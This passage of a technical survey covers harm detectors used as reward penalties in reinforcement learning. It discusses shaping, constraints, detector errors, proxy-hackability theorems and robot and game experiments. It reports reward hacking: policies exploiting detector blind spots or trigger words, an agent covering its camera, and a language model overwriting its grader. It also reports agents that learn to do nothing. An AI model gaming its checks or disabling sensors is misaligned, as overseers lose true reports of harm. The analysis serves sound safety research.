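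Shaping has even less effect on policy-gradient training than the theorem suggests. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that potential-based shaping leaves the discounted advantage of every action unchanged, so it preserves the average update as well as the best policy. In REINFORCE, shaping lowers the return from each step by Φ(s), which is a baseline because it depends on the state but not the action, as *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives for the undiscounted case. A harm predictor used as Φ can make the updates less noisy, but it can't change their average direction.

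In return, the guarantee holds even if the predictor is wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that it holds for any potential, including one that changes during training. For changing potentials, Bahrpeyma adds the condition that each step must score the state the agent left with the predictor version current at that time, and the next state with the version current on arrival. Recomputing only one of an old step's two potentials with a newer predictor breaks the cancellation. If the same faulty predictor were instead used as a direct penalty, it could make a harmful policy the best one.

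The guarantee applies to the best policy and doesn't ensure that a real training run goes well. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) found that potential-based rewards sped up the training of a running robot only marginally, though they were less sensitive to how the designer scaled them. *RECREG* (2026) describes tests of two potential-based versions of a safety cost. One made learning less stable, and with one algorithm the policy collapsed into the safest possible behavior and earned no task reward. The other improved both safety and task performance with that algorithm.

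Shaping can also help train the predictor itself. Collisions are so rare in driving data that a risk model gets little signal from most frames. *ScenePilot* (2026) adds a potential-based term to the model's training targets, then adds the potential back to the output to recover the risk on its original scale.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that potential differences are the only added rewards guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment, apart from rescaling the reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that this remains true even when the guarantee only has to cover a much smaller set of environments. A penalty that forbids something the original reward allowed cannot have this guarantee, so the designer needs another way to estimate how much the penalty lowers performance on the original task.

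### What the penalty can cost

Lipton and colleagues give such an estimate for their catastrophe predictor, which they call a fear model. They trained their agents with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. Their first theorem still applies to any training method because it is about the best policy.

The theorem assumes a task reward between 0 and 1 at every step and a "danger zone" of states close to a catastrophe. Let R(π) be a policy's average task reward per step, and D(π) the share of its steps that it spends in the danger zone. Let π* be the best policy for the task alone, and suppose that D(π*) is at most ε. Training subtracts λ for every step in the danger zone, and π̃ is the best policy under this penalized reward. The theorem states that π̃ loses at most λε of task reward per step compared with π*. The proof takes three steps:

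1. Under the penalized reward, π* scores R(π*) − λD(π*), which is at least R(π*) − λε.
2. π̃ is the best policy under that reward, so its own score, R(π̃) − λD(π̃), is at least as high.
3. The penalty λD(π̃) can't be negative, so R(π̃) by itself is at least R(π*) − λε.

If λ is 0.5 and the best task policy spends 1% of its steps in the danger zone, the penalty reduces the average reward per step by at most 0.005.

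The theorem bounds lost return, not the number of catastrophes. With λ = 0, the bound holds, but the agent is as dangerous as one with no fear model. For a positive λ, the inequality in step 2 implies that π̃ spends at most a fraction ε of its steps in the danger zone, because R(π̃) can't exceed R(π*). But this requires the fear model to mark the zone without error and training to find the best policy. Lipton and colleagues worried about agents that keep returning to catastrophes during training, which the theorem doesn't cover. Their second theorem deals with errors in the fear model.

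The assumption that ε is small matters more than the algebra. It means that the policy with the highest task reward almost never comes near danger. Under that assumption, a harm penalty sacrifices little task reward, but perfect training on the task reward alone would also produce a safe agent. Designers often add a penalty because harmful behavior earns more task reward, which breaks the assumption. If the highest-reward policy for a programming agent cheats on half its tasks, ε is about 0.5, and with λ = 1 the bound allows a loss of half the maximum reward. The penalty is meant to make the agent give up the reward from cheating, but the bound on lost reward is weakest where designers most need the penalty.

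### A limit on harm instead of a price

With a fixed penalty weight λ, an agent will still cause harm if doing so increases the task return by more than the penalty. Training can instead maximize the task return subject to a limit c on the expected harm score per episode.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that limits are a better default than fixed penalties when a requirement is not negotiable. People can't tell from the penalty coefficient, λ, how much harm will remain, so they have to find an acceptable value by trial and error. In one task they cite, which required a neural network to drop half its connections, a search over fixed coefficients took seven full training runs, while a method with a limit took one. Their examples come from ordinary neural-network training, not reinforcement learning, but searching for λ in reinforcement learning also requires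 repeated runs. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) calls the resulting trade-off brittle, because a badly tuned safety term either fails to prevent violations or makes the policy too cautious.

Sometimes no penalty λ produces the crash rate the designer wants. Suppose the robot has two routes. The fast one earns 10 points and has a 20% chance of a crash, and the slow one earns 8 and never crashes. The fast route is better for any λ below 10 and the slow one for any λ above 10, so the crash rate is either 20% or zero. A designer who can accept 5% would want the robot to take the fast route a quarter of the time, for an average of 8.5 points. That mixture is optimal only at λ = 10, where every other mixture is equally good.

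A common way to enforce a limit is to let λ adjust itself. After each batch, the program compares the average harm score per episode, D̂, with the limit and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + α(D̂ − c))

where α is a step size. With a limit of 0.02, a measured score of 0.05 and α = 10, λ rises by 0.3. Once the policy is safer than it needs to be, λ falls again and the task reward counts for more. Between updates, the policy trains on the same penalized reward as before. In the two-route example λ would settle near 10, though it could also swing back and forth across 10 while the robot switched routes. On a similar problem, Ramirez and colleagues needed a damped version of the update to reach the right answer.

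Accountability is a good reason to write down a limit on harm, even if the training run uses a fixed penalty. Raising the permitted crash rate from 2% to 4% visibly weakens a safety requirement, whereas lowering the penalty weight λ from 10 to 8 seems like tuning a setting.

A limit on the detector's score limits harm only to the extent that the detector is accurate. If the detector misses half of all crashes, a policy can meet a 2% limit on flagged episodes while crashing in 4% of all episodes. If the detector has a 5% false positive rate, even a harmless policy exceeds the 2% limit. The penalty weight λ then keeps rising until training breaks down or the policy finds behavior that triggers fewer false alarms. That behavior may have nothing to do with safety.

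### Harm the agent did not cause

Unavoidable harm has the same effect on λ as false alarms. A ball may come too fast for any robot to dodge, and the detector will correctly report a hit. The label records that harm occurred, but not whether the agent caused it or could have prevented it.

With a fixed λ, policy-gradient training partly corrects for penalties the robot can't avoid. If a ball will hit the robot whatever it does, the penalty is the same for every action, and a state-dependent baseline subtracts it. The hit adds noise to the updates but doesn't push the policy toward any action in that state. The robot can still learn to avoid situations where unavoidable harm is common. That is desirable in dodge-ball, but a rescue robot with the same penalty might learn to stay away from accidents.

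Subtracting the unavoidable part can also remove a penalty that ought to apply. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) gives the example of a camper in a dry forest. Camping at a safe spot earns 10 points, while camping at an easier but unsafe spot earns 20 and burns the forest down. The penalty for a burned forest is 100 points, but an arsonist will burn it in any case. Safe camping therefore totals −90 and unsafe camping −80, so an agent that maximizes reward learns to start the fire itself. Herlau's method penalizes the agent for a fire only if its own actions were an actual cause of it, which makes safe camping score higher.

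*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) compares the agent with a default safe policy, such as braking as hard as possible. The method replays the situation in a simulator with the same random disturbances, but with the default policy in control. If the agent hits a barrier with a severity of 5 and braking would have led to a severity of 3, the harm is 2. If braking would also have led to a severity of 5, the harm is zero. The constraint then applies only to harm the agent added, so unavoidable crashes no longer drive λ upward.

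The experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, with an adjustable multiplier to train a simulated rover and a truck that had to park a trailer. Under the best version of the harm constraint, the rover caused harm in 2% of runs, compared with 4–10% under six constraints that make no case-by-case comparison. The truck caused harm in 11% of runs, compared with 16–23%. These figures use the paper's own definition of harm, which favors the method trained on it. A simpler measure is how often the agent stayed safe when braking would have kept it safe. On that measure, the best version for the truck only tied with the best of the six other constraints, at 94%. The best version for the rover limited the probability of harm, but it did worse on the truck than the version that limited the severity of harm.

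The two approaches give different results in the campfire example. Vaskov and colleagues compare the outcome with that of a safe default. The forest burns whether or not the agent camps safely, so this comparison finds no added harm, or at most the harm of an earlier fire. Herlau uses a definition of causation that also depends on what would have happened without the arsonist. Most people would probably blame the camper, which favors Herlau's definition, but that definition requires someone to supply a causal model of the situation, while Vaskov and colleagues need only a simulator and a default policy.

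Without a simulator, even the simpler comparison is hard to make. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm as an outcome worse than the same person would have had under a baseline action. A patient who has surgery might have done better on medication, but nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. Data on many patients can show which treatment is better on average, but not how often that treatment is worse for an individual. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume a correlation between a patient's two outcomes, and they recommend trying a range of values because no data can determine the correct one.

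The choice can make a large difference. Suppose surgery improves a patient's score by 1 point on average, and scores under each treatment follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. By their formula, surgery harms about 24% of patients if the two outcomes are uncorrelated, and about 1% if the correlation is 0.9. Recordings of a robot have the same gap, because they show only what happened after the action it took. A detector trained on them can learn to recognize collisions, but it needs labels from a simulator, human judgment or an assumption like the one about correlation to learn which collisions the robot caused.

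## What theory says about imperfect detectors

Even a detector trained on perfect labels will miss some harm and flag some harmless behavior. Whether its penalty deters harm depends on how often it makes each kind of mistake and how much the agent gains from the harmful act.

Suppose a harmful act earns a task reward of b and an acceptable one earns g. The detector flags the harmful act with probability q (its recall) and the acceptable act with probability f (its false positive rate), and each flag costs λ. On average, the harmful act earns b − λq and the acceptable act earns g − λf. If q is greater than f, training favors the acceptable act when

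λ > (b − g)/(q − f)

With b = 3, g = 1, q = 0.9 and f = 0.05, λ has to exceed 2/0.85, or about 2.4. For a form of harm that the detector catches only 10% of the time, λ has to exceed 2/0.05, or 40. If the detector never catches it, no λ works, and raising λ makes matters worse because only the acceptable act is ever penalized.

A λ of 40 isn't practical either. The acceptable act would earn 1 − 40 × 0.05 = −1 on average, so an agent that can do nothing, for a reward of 0 and no risk of a flag, would do nothing. To keep the acceptable act worthwhile, λ has to stay below g/f, which is 20 here. Any λ between 2.4 and 20 deters the harm that the detector catches 90% of the time, but no λ below 20 deters the harm it catches 10% of the time. With these numbers, the detector has to catch a form of harm more than 15% of the time for a λ below 20 to deter it.

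Flags also have to come early enough for the agent to avoid the failure. In the pole-balancing task, Lipton and colleagues noticed that on bad runs their fear model gave a nonzero risk only in the last five moves before a failure. By then the agent could no longer recover, so the penalty was the same whatever it did. On good runs the model often gave risks of 0.1 to 0.5.

### Blind spots within reach

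A detector can have high average recall and still miss one kind of harm entirely, and no penalty deters harm that is never detected. Suppose the detector catches 92% of the cases of a common harm, which makes up 98% of the harmful cases in a test set, and none of the remaining 2%. Its overall recall is 90%. With λ = 5, the common harm earns an average reward of −1.6, the acceptable act earns 0.75 and the undetected harm earns 3. Training moves the policy toward the undetected harm, and recall on the policy's own behavior falls from 90% to zero, although the detector hasn't changed. The detector's lowest recall on any kind of harm the policy can produce therefore matters more than its average recall.

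"Within reach" is an important condition, because a policy gradient can only reinforce what the policy tries. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, compare two training runs that start from the same policy. One uses the true reward, and the other uses a proxy that is wrong only on some set of outputs. They prove that the two policies stay within a distance ε of each other up to training time T if the starting policy gives those outputs a total probability of at most

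2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T))

Here ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs, Δ is the proxy's largest error, and B is the length of the longest vector that the policy uses to describe an output. With Δ = B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is about 5 in a million at T = 1 and 2 in ten billion at T = 2, so the guarantee weakens very quickly as training goes on. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a more probable blind spot may also stay harmless. The proof assumes a simple kind of policy, a single prompt, exact gradients and very small steps.

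Some errors matter little even when the policy often encounters them. According to Shang and colleagues, a wrongly low reward usually does no damage if the output was worse than average. It can even help when the output is mediocre, because the policy might otherwise settle on that output and stop improving. A false alarm from a harm predictor can help in the same way.

### Random and systematic errors

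Most of the recent theory concerns verifiers, which check whether a language model's answers are correct. A verifier's "false positive" is a wrong answer it accepts, which corresponds to a missed harm, and its "false negative" is a correct answer it rejects, which corresponds to a false alarm.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or the answer, such as whether a particular word appears. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error by using that word, but it can't learn to trigger a random one.

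Random errors are also easy to correct for. If the detector flags every harmful step with probability q and every harmless step with probability f, its average score is f + (q − f)h, where h is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. With a penalty weight of λ, the average penalty is λf + λ(q − f)h. In episodes of fixed length, the total from the λf term is the same for every policy, so training with this detector has the same objective as training with a perfect one at the smaller weight λ(q − f). If q − f is 0.85, a designer who wants an effective weight of 5 can set λ to 5/0.85, or about 5.9. However, if the agent can end episodes early, it can avoid false alarms by doing so.

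The factor q − f, or Youden's index J, also appears in Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. They model GRPO training as a choice between good and bad answers, where only the verifier's verdict earns reward. The probability p of a bad answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is positive, bad answers die out, and the size of J affects only how fast. If J is negative, bad answers take over. In experiments on Python tasks with artificial errors, the switch came at J = 0, as predicted. But their model gives bad answers no extra reward of their own. If harm earns more than acceptable behavior, a positive J isn't enough, because J has to exceed (b − g)/λ.

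Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random error training can tolerate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Python problems and sometimes inverted every test result for a whole group of responses. When they did this to 20% of groups, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the error-free run, although, given the uncertainty, the loss could have been as large as 2.9 points. Inverting a group reverses all its advantages, so if a fraction p of groups is inverted, the average update before clipping is 1 − 2p times the correct one. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up, and they state that this does not model a verifier with persistent blind spots.

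Egashira and colleagues built such blind spots into a perfect checker for decimal arithmetic. One version accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python". *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy reached 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" flaw and 0.6% with the "python" flaw (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). With the "Certainly" flaw, the model mostly kept its correct reasoning and added the word, whereas with the "python" flaw it wrote code and made up the output. The damage therefore depended on what else the model did when it used the trigger word.

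A checker's error rate before training can be a misleading guide to how well training will go, as another pair of flaws shows. One checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one, and the model's accuracy stopped improving too early. A second checker accepted such answers on one side only. It made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse because the reward pushed the model toward answers that were consistently too high or too low.

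Systematic false alarms did less damage to accuracy, but they changed the model's behavior. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A harm detector biased against a dialect or topic could similarly remove that dialect or topic from a model's output, while every measure of harm and task performance looked good.

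Not every persistent error leads to exploitation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared small coding models trained on a widely used test suite, with about three tests per task, to models trained on a suite with about 105 per task. In runs of one model, the weaker suite accepted 2,821 programs that the stronger one rejected, and an audit confirmed that about 48% of them were wrong. Yet the share of such programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and accuracy on new tasks was only 0.2 points lower than with the stronger suite. The largest group of errors contained 55 programs, all different, so there was probably no single trick for the model to learn. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still find one.

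Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. They also point out that there is a theory of random errors, but not yet one of errors that the policy can exploit under GRPO.

### Accuracy on old data

A detector learns from the situations that an earlier policy visited. Suppose the detector is wrong everywhere in one corridor, but the earlier policy spent only 0.1% of its time there. The detector's error rate on data from that policy can be as low as 0.1%, but it rises to 100% if the new policy spends all its time in the corridor.

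In general, the error rate under a new policy can be as high as the old error rate multiplied by the largest factor by which visits to any state have grown. In the corridor, that factor is 1,000. A low training error therefore guarantees good behavior only if it is low compared with the share of the data from each state the new policy might seek out. Most possible camera images and texts never appear in the data, so no realistic training error is low enough for that guarantee. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, although that test involved no reinforcement learning.

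Lipton and colleagues' second theorem bounds the loss from using a fear model trained on N examples instead of a perfect one. It compares the best policy under each model by the return they earn once the correct penalties apply. If both agents discount the future equally, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average loss per step is at most of the order of

λ · (VC + log(1/δ)) / N

where VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how many different labelings the fear model could fit. The argument has three main steps:

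1. A mistake by the fear model in some state changes the penalty there by at most λ.
2. These changes add up over the future, but discounting limits the total.
3. A standard result from learning theory limits the average error rate to 3,200 × (VC + log(1/δ))/N.

The theorem also covers the case where the agent plans with a smaller discount factor. Doing so makes the agent less sensitive to the fear model's mistakes about later states, but adds a loss because the agent gives less weight to future rewards.

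Step 3 assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the states that the finished policy visits. This assumption fails because the agent collected the examples before that policy existed. Training on batches that are half dangerous and half safe changes the distribution again. The 1/N rate also requires that some version of the fear model could label every state correctly. Even then, the constant is so large that, with a VC dimension of 1,000, guaranteeing an error rate below 1% would take about 320 million examples. The theorem is more useful for showing what the loss depends on than for calculating it.

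An appendix to the paper deals with a fear model that keeps learning. Each new version learns from states that the previous policy visited, but the next policy is the one that will use it. This adds a term to the bound, proportional to

λ · ∫ |ω_{t+1}(s) − ω_t(s)| ds

where ω_t(s) is how often policy t visits state s. The integral adds up how much the visits changed. Collecting more examples doesn't shrink this term, but changing the policy more slowly does. A frozen detector is in a worse position, because the changes accumulate. If each update moves 0.5% of the policy's visits to new states, a detector retrained after every update faces a shift of about 0.5%. After 100 updates, a frozen one could face a shift of 50%.

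Retraining a detector is also risky, because a successful policy produces few examples of harm. Suppose designers retrain it on the latest 10,000 episodes. If harm occurs once in 100 episodes, the data contain about 100 examples. If training cuts harm to once in 100,000 episodes, the data usually contain none, and a detector that labels everything safe makes no errors on them. The penalty then disappears and the harm can return. Lipton and colleagues guard against this by keeping dangerous states in a separate store and never discarding them, which is practical because catastrophes are rare.

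### Five ways to fail

The detector's score can fall during training even when the penalty has failed. Designers need evidence beyond the score to find out what went wrong.

| Failure | What the policy learns | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | A form of harm that the detector rarely flags | People check a sample of unflagged episodes |
| Excessive caution | To avoid harmless behavior or do nothing | Task reward falls along with the harm score |
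| Unfamiliar situations | To act in states where the score is arbitrary | People label new states and compare the scores |
| Interference with the sensor | To block or alter what the detector measures | A second sensor, kept out of the reward, still records harm |
| Forgetting | To avoid a harm and later return to it | Each new detector takes a fixed test on old harms |

A larger penalty gives an agent more to gain by interfering with its sensor. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites a robot that tricked the reward model by moving between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Suppose an agent with the same b, g and f as before can cover its camera at the start of a 100-step episode, after which the detector never flags anything. With λ = 5, acceptable behavior earns 75 points with the camera working, while harmful behavior earns 300 with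 it covered, a gain of 225. An agent that never does harm still gains 25 points by covering the camera, because it avoids the penalties for false alarms. Each extra point of λ adds 5 points to both gains. A separate penalty for covering the camera could prevent this, but it would need its own reliable detector.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, discuss the extreme case, an agent that short-circuits its reward signal. They define misalignment as the average difference between the agent's goal and the designer's, over the histories that the agent's own policy produces. By this measure, a detector that works perfectly until it is disabled is a poor one if the agent disables it. Testing the detector early in training may not reveal the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a language model could overwrite the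 program that graded its code. Its first attempts failed and it backed off, but later attempts succeeded, and the model ended up hacking the grader 99.9% of the time.

### Theorems on proxy rewards

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy can never mislead. They call two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, no choice that scores higher on the proxy is worse for the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth more to the owner.

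The first proxy also fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise earns an average of 0.5 from both the proxy and the owner, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the owner. Policy-gradient methods train policies that act at random in this way.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. Their theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current step, and a set of policies that allows small changes to the action probabilities in every direction. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the two rewards' weights point in different directions, some small change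 in these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy.

A detector with purely random errors passes this test in episodes of fixed length once the designer has rescaled λ, but hardly any other imperfect detector does. Skalse and colleagues show that if the agent can choose only among a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy with a different ranking exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

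The same paper extends the impossibility result to learned models of how the environment behaves, such as one a robot might use to predict the next few seconds. On large sets of policies, nearly every inaccurate model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. As a partial answer, the paper offers a way to calculate how far ahead an agent can safely plan if designers tolerate small mistakes.

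Hackability is a very strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what designers worry about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, but the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, a robot that misses some opportunities but still improves on its starting policy has not hacked its reward.

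A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near such a reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the reference policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy can raise that probability to 1/t, which adds at least about 1 to its average reward. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 at t = 100 and 0.002 at t = 10,000. With even larger errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while doing no better on the true goal than the reference.

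Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. But a detector's errors are rarely independent of harm, since a blind spot is by definition a place where errors and harm coincide.

A harm score between 0 and 1 can't make the reward arbitrarily large, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe they describe. A designer loses this protection by using the network's raw output, which can fall far below zero, instead of converting it to a probability.

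A bounded score doesn't make a weak KL penalty safe. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each output's probability under the reference policy by e^(reward/β) and then rescales. With λ = 5, the undetected harm from earlier gets a reward of 3 and the acceptable act gets 0.75, a difference of 2.25. If the reference policy chooses that harm once for every 1,000 acceptable acts, the trained policy chooses it about 1% of the time at β = 1, 8% at β = 0.5 and 99% at β = 0.2. For robots, the type of penalty also matters. Kwa and colleagues cite work by Laidlaw and colleagues showing that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective, and that penalizing changes in which states the agent visits may work better.

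Two results describe how true reward changes as a designer relies more heavily on a proxy to choose among a model's outputs. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a bound for picking the highest-scoring of n outputs. For a fixed error in the reward model, the loss of true reward can grow with the square root of n, so 100 times as many candidates can mean 10 times the loss. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Neither result covers policy-gradient updates. If the second also held during training, designers could stop when true harm began to rise.

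### When an imperfect signal is safe to optimize

A detector doesn't need to be accurate about every policy. Let π* be the best policy for the intended objective, with true harm h, and let π̂ be the policy that training finds with the detector's score d. If π̂ scores at least as high as π* on the training objective, then

J_intended(π*) − J_intended(π̂) ≤ λ · (false alarms on π* + missed harm on π̂)

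Here, "false alarms" means the average total per episode by which d exceeds h, and "missed harm" means the average total by which d falls below h. The inequality follows from the difference between the two objectives, λ · E[Σ(h − d)]. π* can score higher under the intended objective than under the training objective only because of false alarms, and π̂ can score lower only because of missed harm.

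If λ = 5 and the detector averages 0.05 false alarms per episode on the best policy and 0.02 missed hits per episode on the trained policy, the loss is at most 0.35 points. This bound holds even if the detector is wrong about every other policy, as long as training does not get stuck on one of them. A test set collected from the starting policy does not measure either of these error rates.

Designers can estimate missed harm by having people check a random sample of the finished policy's episodes, including unflagged ones. False alarms on the best policy are harder to measure because nobody has that policy, though recordings of careful human operators may be a fair substitute. If the checks reveal a blind spot, adding the missed cases to the training data and retraining both models may remove it. The new policy then needs its own checks because it may exploit a different blind spot.

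Occasionally using a trusted signal during training can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on every tenth step, models trained with the milder flaws largely recovered, but the "python" flaw required it on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning, so the flawed checker remained just as easy to fool. For cases where no trusted signal is available, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes training the policy against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. This protects against a blind spot only if some proxy in the set penalizes it.

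The inequality also covers interference with the sensor, because a hit that occurs while the camera is covered counts as missed harm. But the people checking the episodes will find that hit only if they have another way to see it.

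## Experiments with robots and game-playing agents

An agent that has learned to avoid a danger stops producing examples of it, and may then forget to avoid it. Lipton and colleagues observed this in a toy game called Adventure Seeker, in which the player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it steps over the top. A standard Q-learning agent soon learned to turn back in time, but with more training it began always walking uphill and off the edge. The agent learned from a store of past experience, and deaths dropped out of the store as they became rare. Lipton and colleagues argue that a large negative reward for dying would stop working for the same reason.

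### Learning to fear lost lives

Their remedy, Intrinsic Fear, trains the fear model alongside the agent. Each lost life serves as a label, so nobody has to mark dangerous states by hand. The program repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores the experience for Q-learning.
2. When the agent dies, the program copies the last kᵣ states into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. The number kᵣ is the *fear radius*.
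3. The fear model trains on a batch drawn half from each buffer. It learns to output F(s), an estimate of the probability that state s leads to a death within kᵣ steps.
4. The Q-network trains toward the target r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ·F(s′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

Without the last term, step 4 is ordinary Q-learning. The penalty weight λ rises from zero to its full value early in training because Lipton and colleagues found this more stable.

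On Adventure Seeker, with a radius of 5 and λ = 40, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task, needed a larger radius. With a small one, some agents balanced the pole for millions of steps, while others got the penalty too late and kept dropping it. Lipton and colleagues increased the radius to 20 so that the danger buffer also held states in which the agent could still save the pole. The agents then far outperformed plain Q-learning. But with a large radius, more recoverable states are labeled dangerous, and an episode shorter than 20 steps adds no safe states.

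Lipton and colleagues tested the fear model on three Atari games, with uneven results. They used a radius of 5 and λ = 0.5, and compared each agent with an otherwise identical one that had no fear model. In Freeway, where a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road, the plain agent never scored in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with a fear model improved rapidly. In Asteroids, the fear model raised the score and reduced deaths. In Seaquest, it raised the score, but the death rate stayed about the same.

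Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest agent was accepting deaths in exchange for points, and the settings make this plausible. If the model perfectly predicts a death for five steps beforehand, the penalties for those steps and the death itself total about 3 units of reward, so the agent still benefits from taking a risk that earns more than that.

The experiments also don't show whether the predictor had to be learned. Intrinsic Fear subtracts a fixed λ from the target when the agent dies, which standard training does not do. Lipton and colleagues found that replaying catastrophes more often didn't help, but they report no results for the fixed penalty alone.

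### Penalties that taught the wrong behavior

Intrinsic Fear has to learn from the agent's deaths, so it is unsuitable for a robot that the first death would destroy. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach fear from a few examples instead. They recorded 38 short sequences that approached a danger and 38 that did not, trained a classifier to tell them apart, and used its score as a penalty for an agent trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method. They tested this in Sidewalk, a simulated street scene where the agent has to walk to a goal. Stepping into the road ends the episode, but the game gives no penalty for it.

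With an older version of the classifier, which scored single images, the agent learned to end its episodes sooner, after 61 steps on average compared with 115 for PPO with no fear signal. This classifier always gave some penalty, which works out to about 0.49 per step. The agent would have lost about 56 points over 115 steps but lost only about 30 over 61, so it did better by walking into the road.

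The new version scored three images at a time and gave a penalty only when the score exceeded a threshold. With thresholds of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.95, episodes lasted 129, 135 and 108 steps. Sanchez and colleagues interpret the longer episodes as learned avoidance. But no version learned the task. The average task reward was at most 0.001, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that relies on a known optimal policy. Long episodes are weak evidence of skill, because an agent that stood still on the sidewalk would last the full 150 steps.

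Hand-engineered penalties can also go wrong in this way. For *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at DeepMind and Berkeley trained a five-fingered robot hand to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force, for a reward of 1. Touch sensors measured each sudden increase in force, m, and a formula turned it into a penalty:

penalty = m / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2)))

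The agent learned with an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. Training updates the actor's weights along the gradient of the critic's estimate.

The hand learned the task quickly without the penalty but hit the block hard. When the penalty was added, it learned not to touch anything, even though the formula makes gentle pressing worthwhile. Jumping from 0 to 5 newtons in one step loses about 5 points, but five steps of 1 newton lose only about 0.6 in total, less than the reward for success. The hand never learned to press gently because it received penalties before it ever earned the reward. A learned detector that gave the same scores would have caused the same failure.

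The researchers solved the problem by adding a second learned signal. They trained five networks to predict the penalty, and gave the hand a bonus when the predictions were wrong and the impact was light. With this bonus, the simulated hand pressed gently and learned as quickly as it had without any penalty. A bonus for surprising motion in general didn't work. They then ran each method three times on a real hand and found the same pattern.

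When a simulated block broke at impacts above 3 newtons, the agent trained on the task reward alone also failed. It broke the block a few times and then learned to leave it alone. The agents trained with the impact penalty and the bonus learned the task. The penalty gave them feedback on how hard each touch was, while the task reward only reflected whether the block broke.

The researchers write that the penalty would ideally reflect the probability of damage, which a robot could learn from experience. They wrote a formula instead because they had too little data on actual damage. Learned harm signals for robots generally have this problem, because someone has to let the robot cause harm, or simulate it, before a model can learn to recognize it.

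### Predicting collisions for a planner

In *Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017), a small, inexpensive radio-controlled car collected its own collision data by driving itself around the hallways of a university building. Its motion sensor and wheel encoder detected each crash, and the car then backed up and continued. People stepped in only when the car flipped over, about every 30 minutes.

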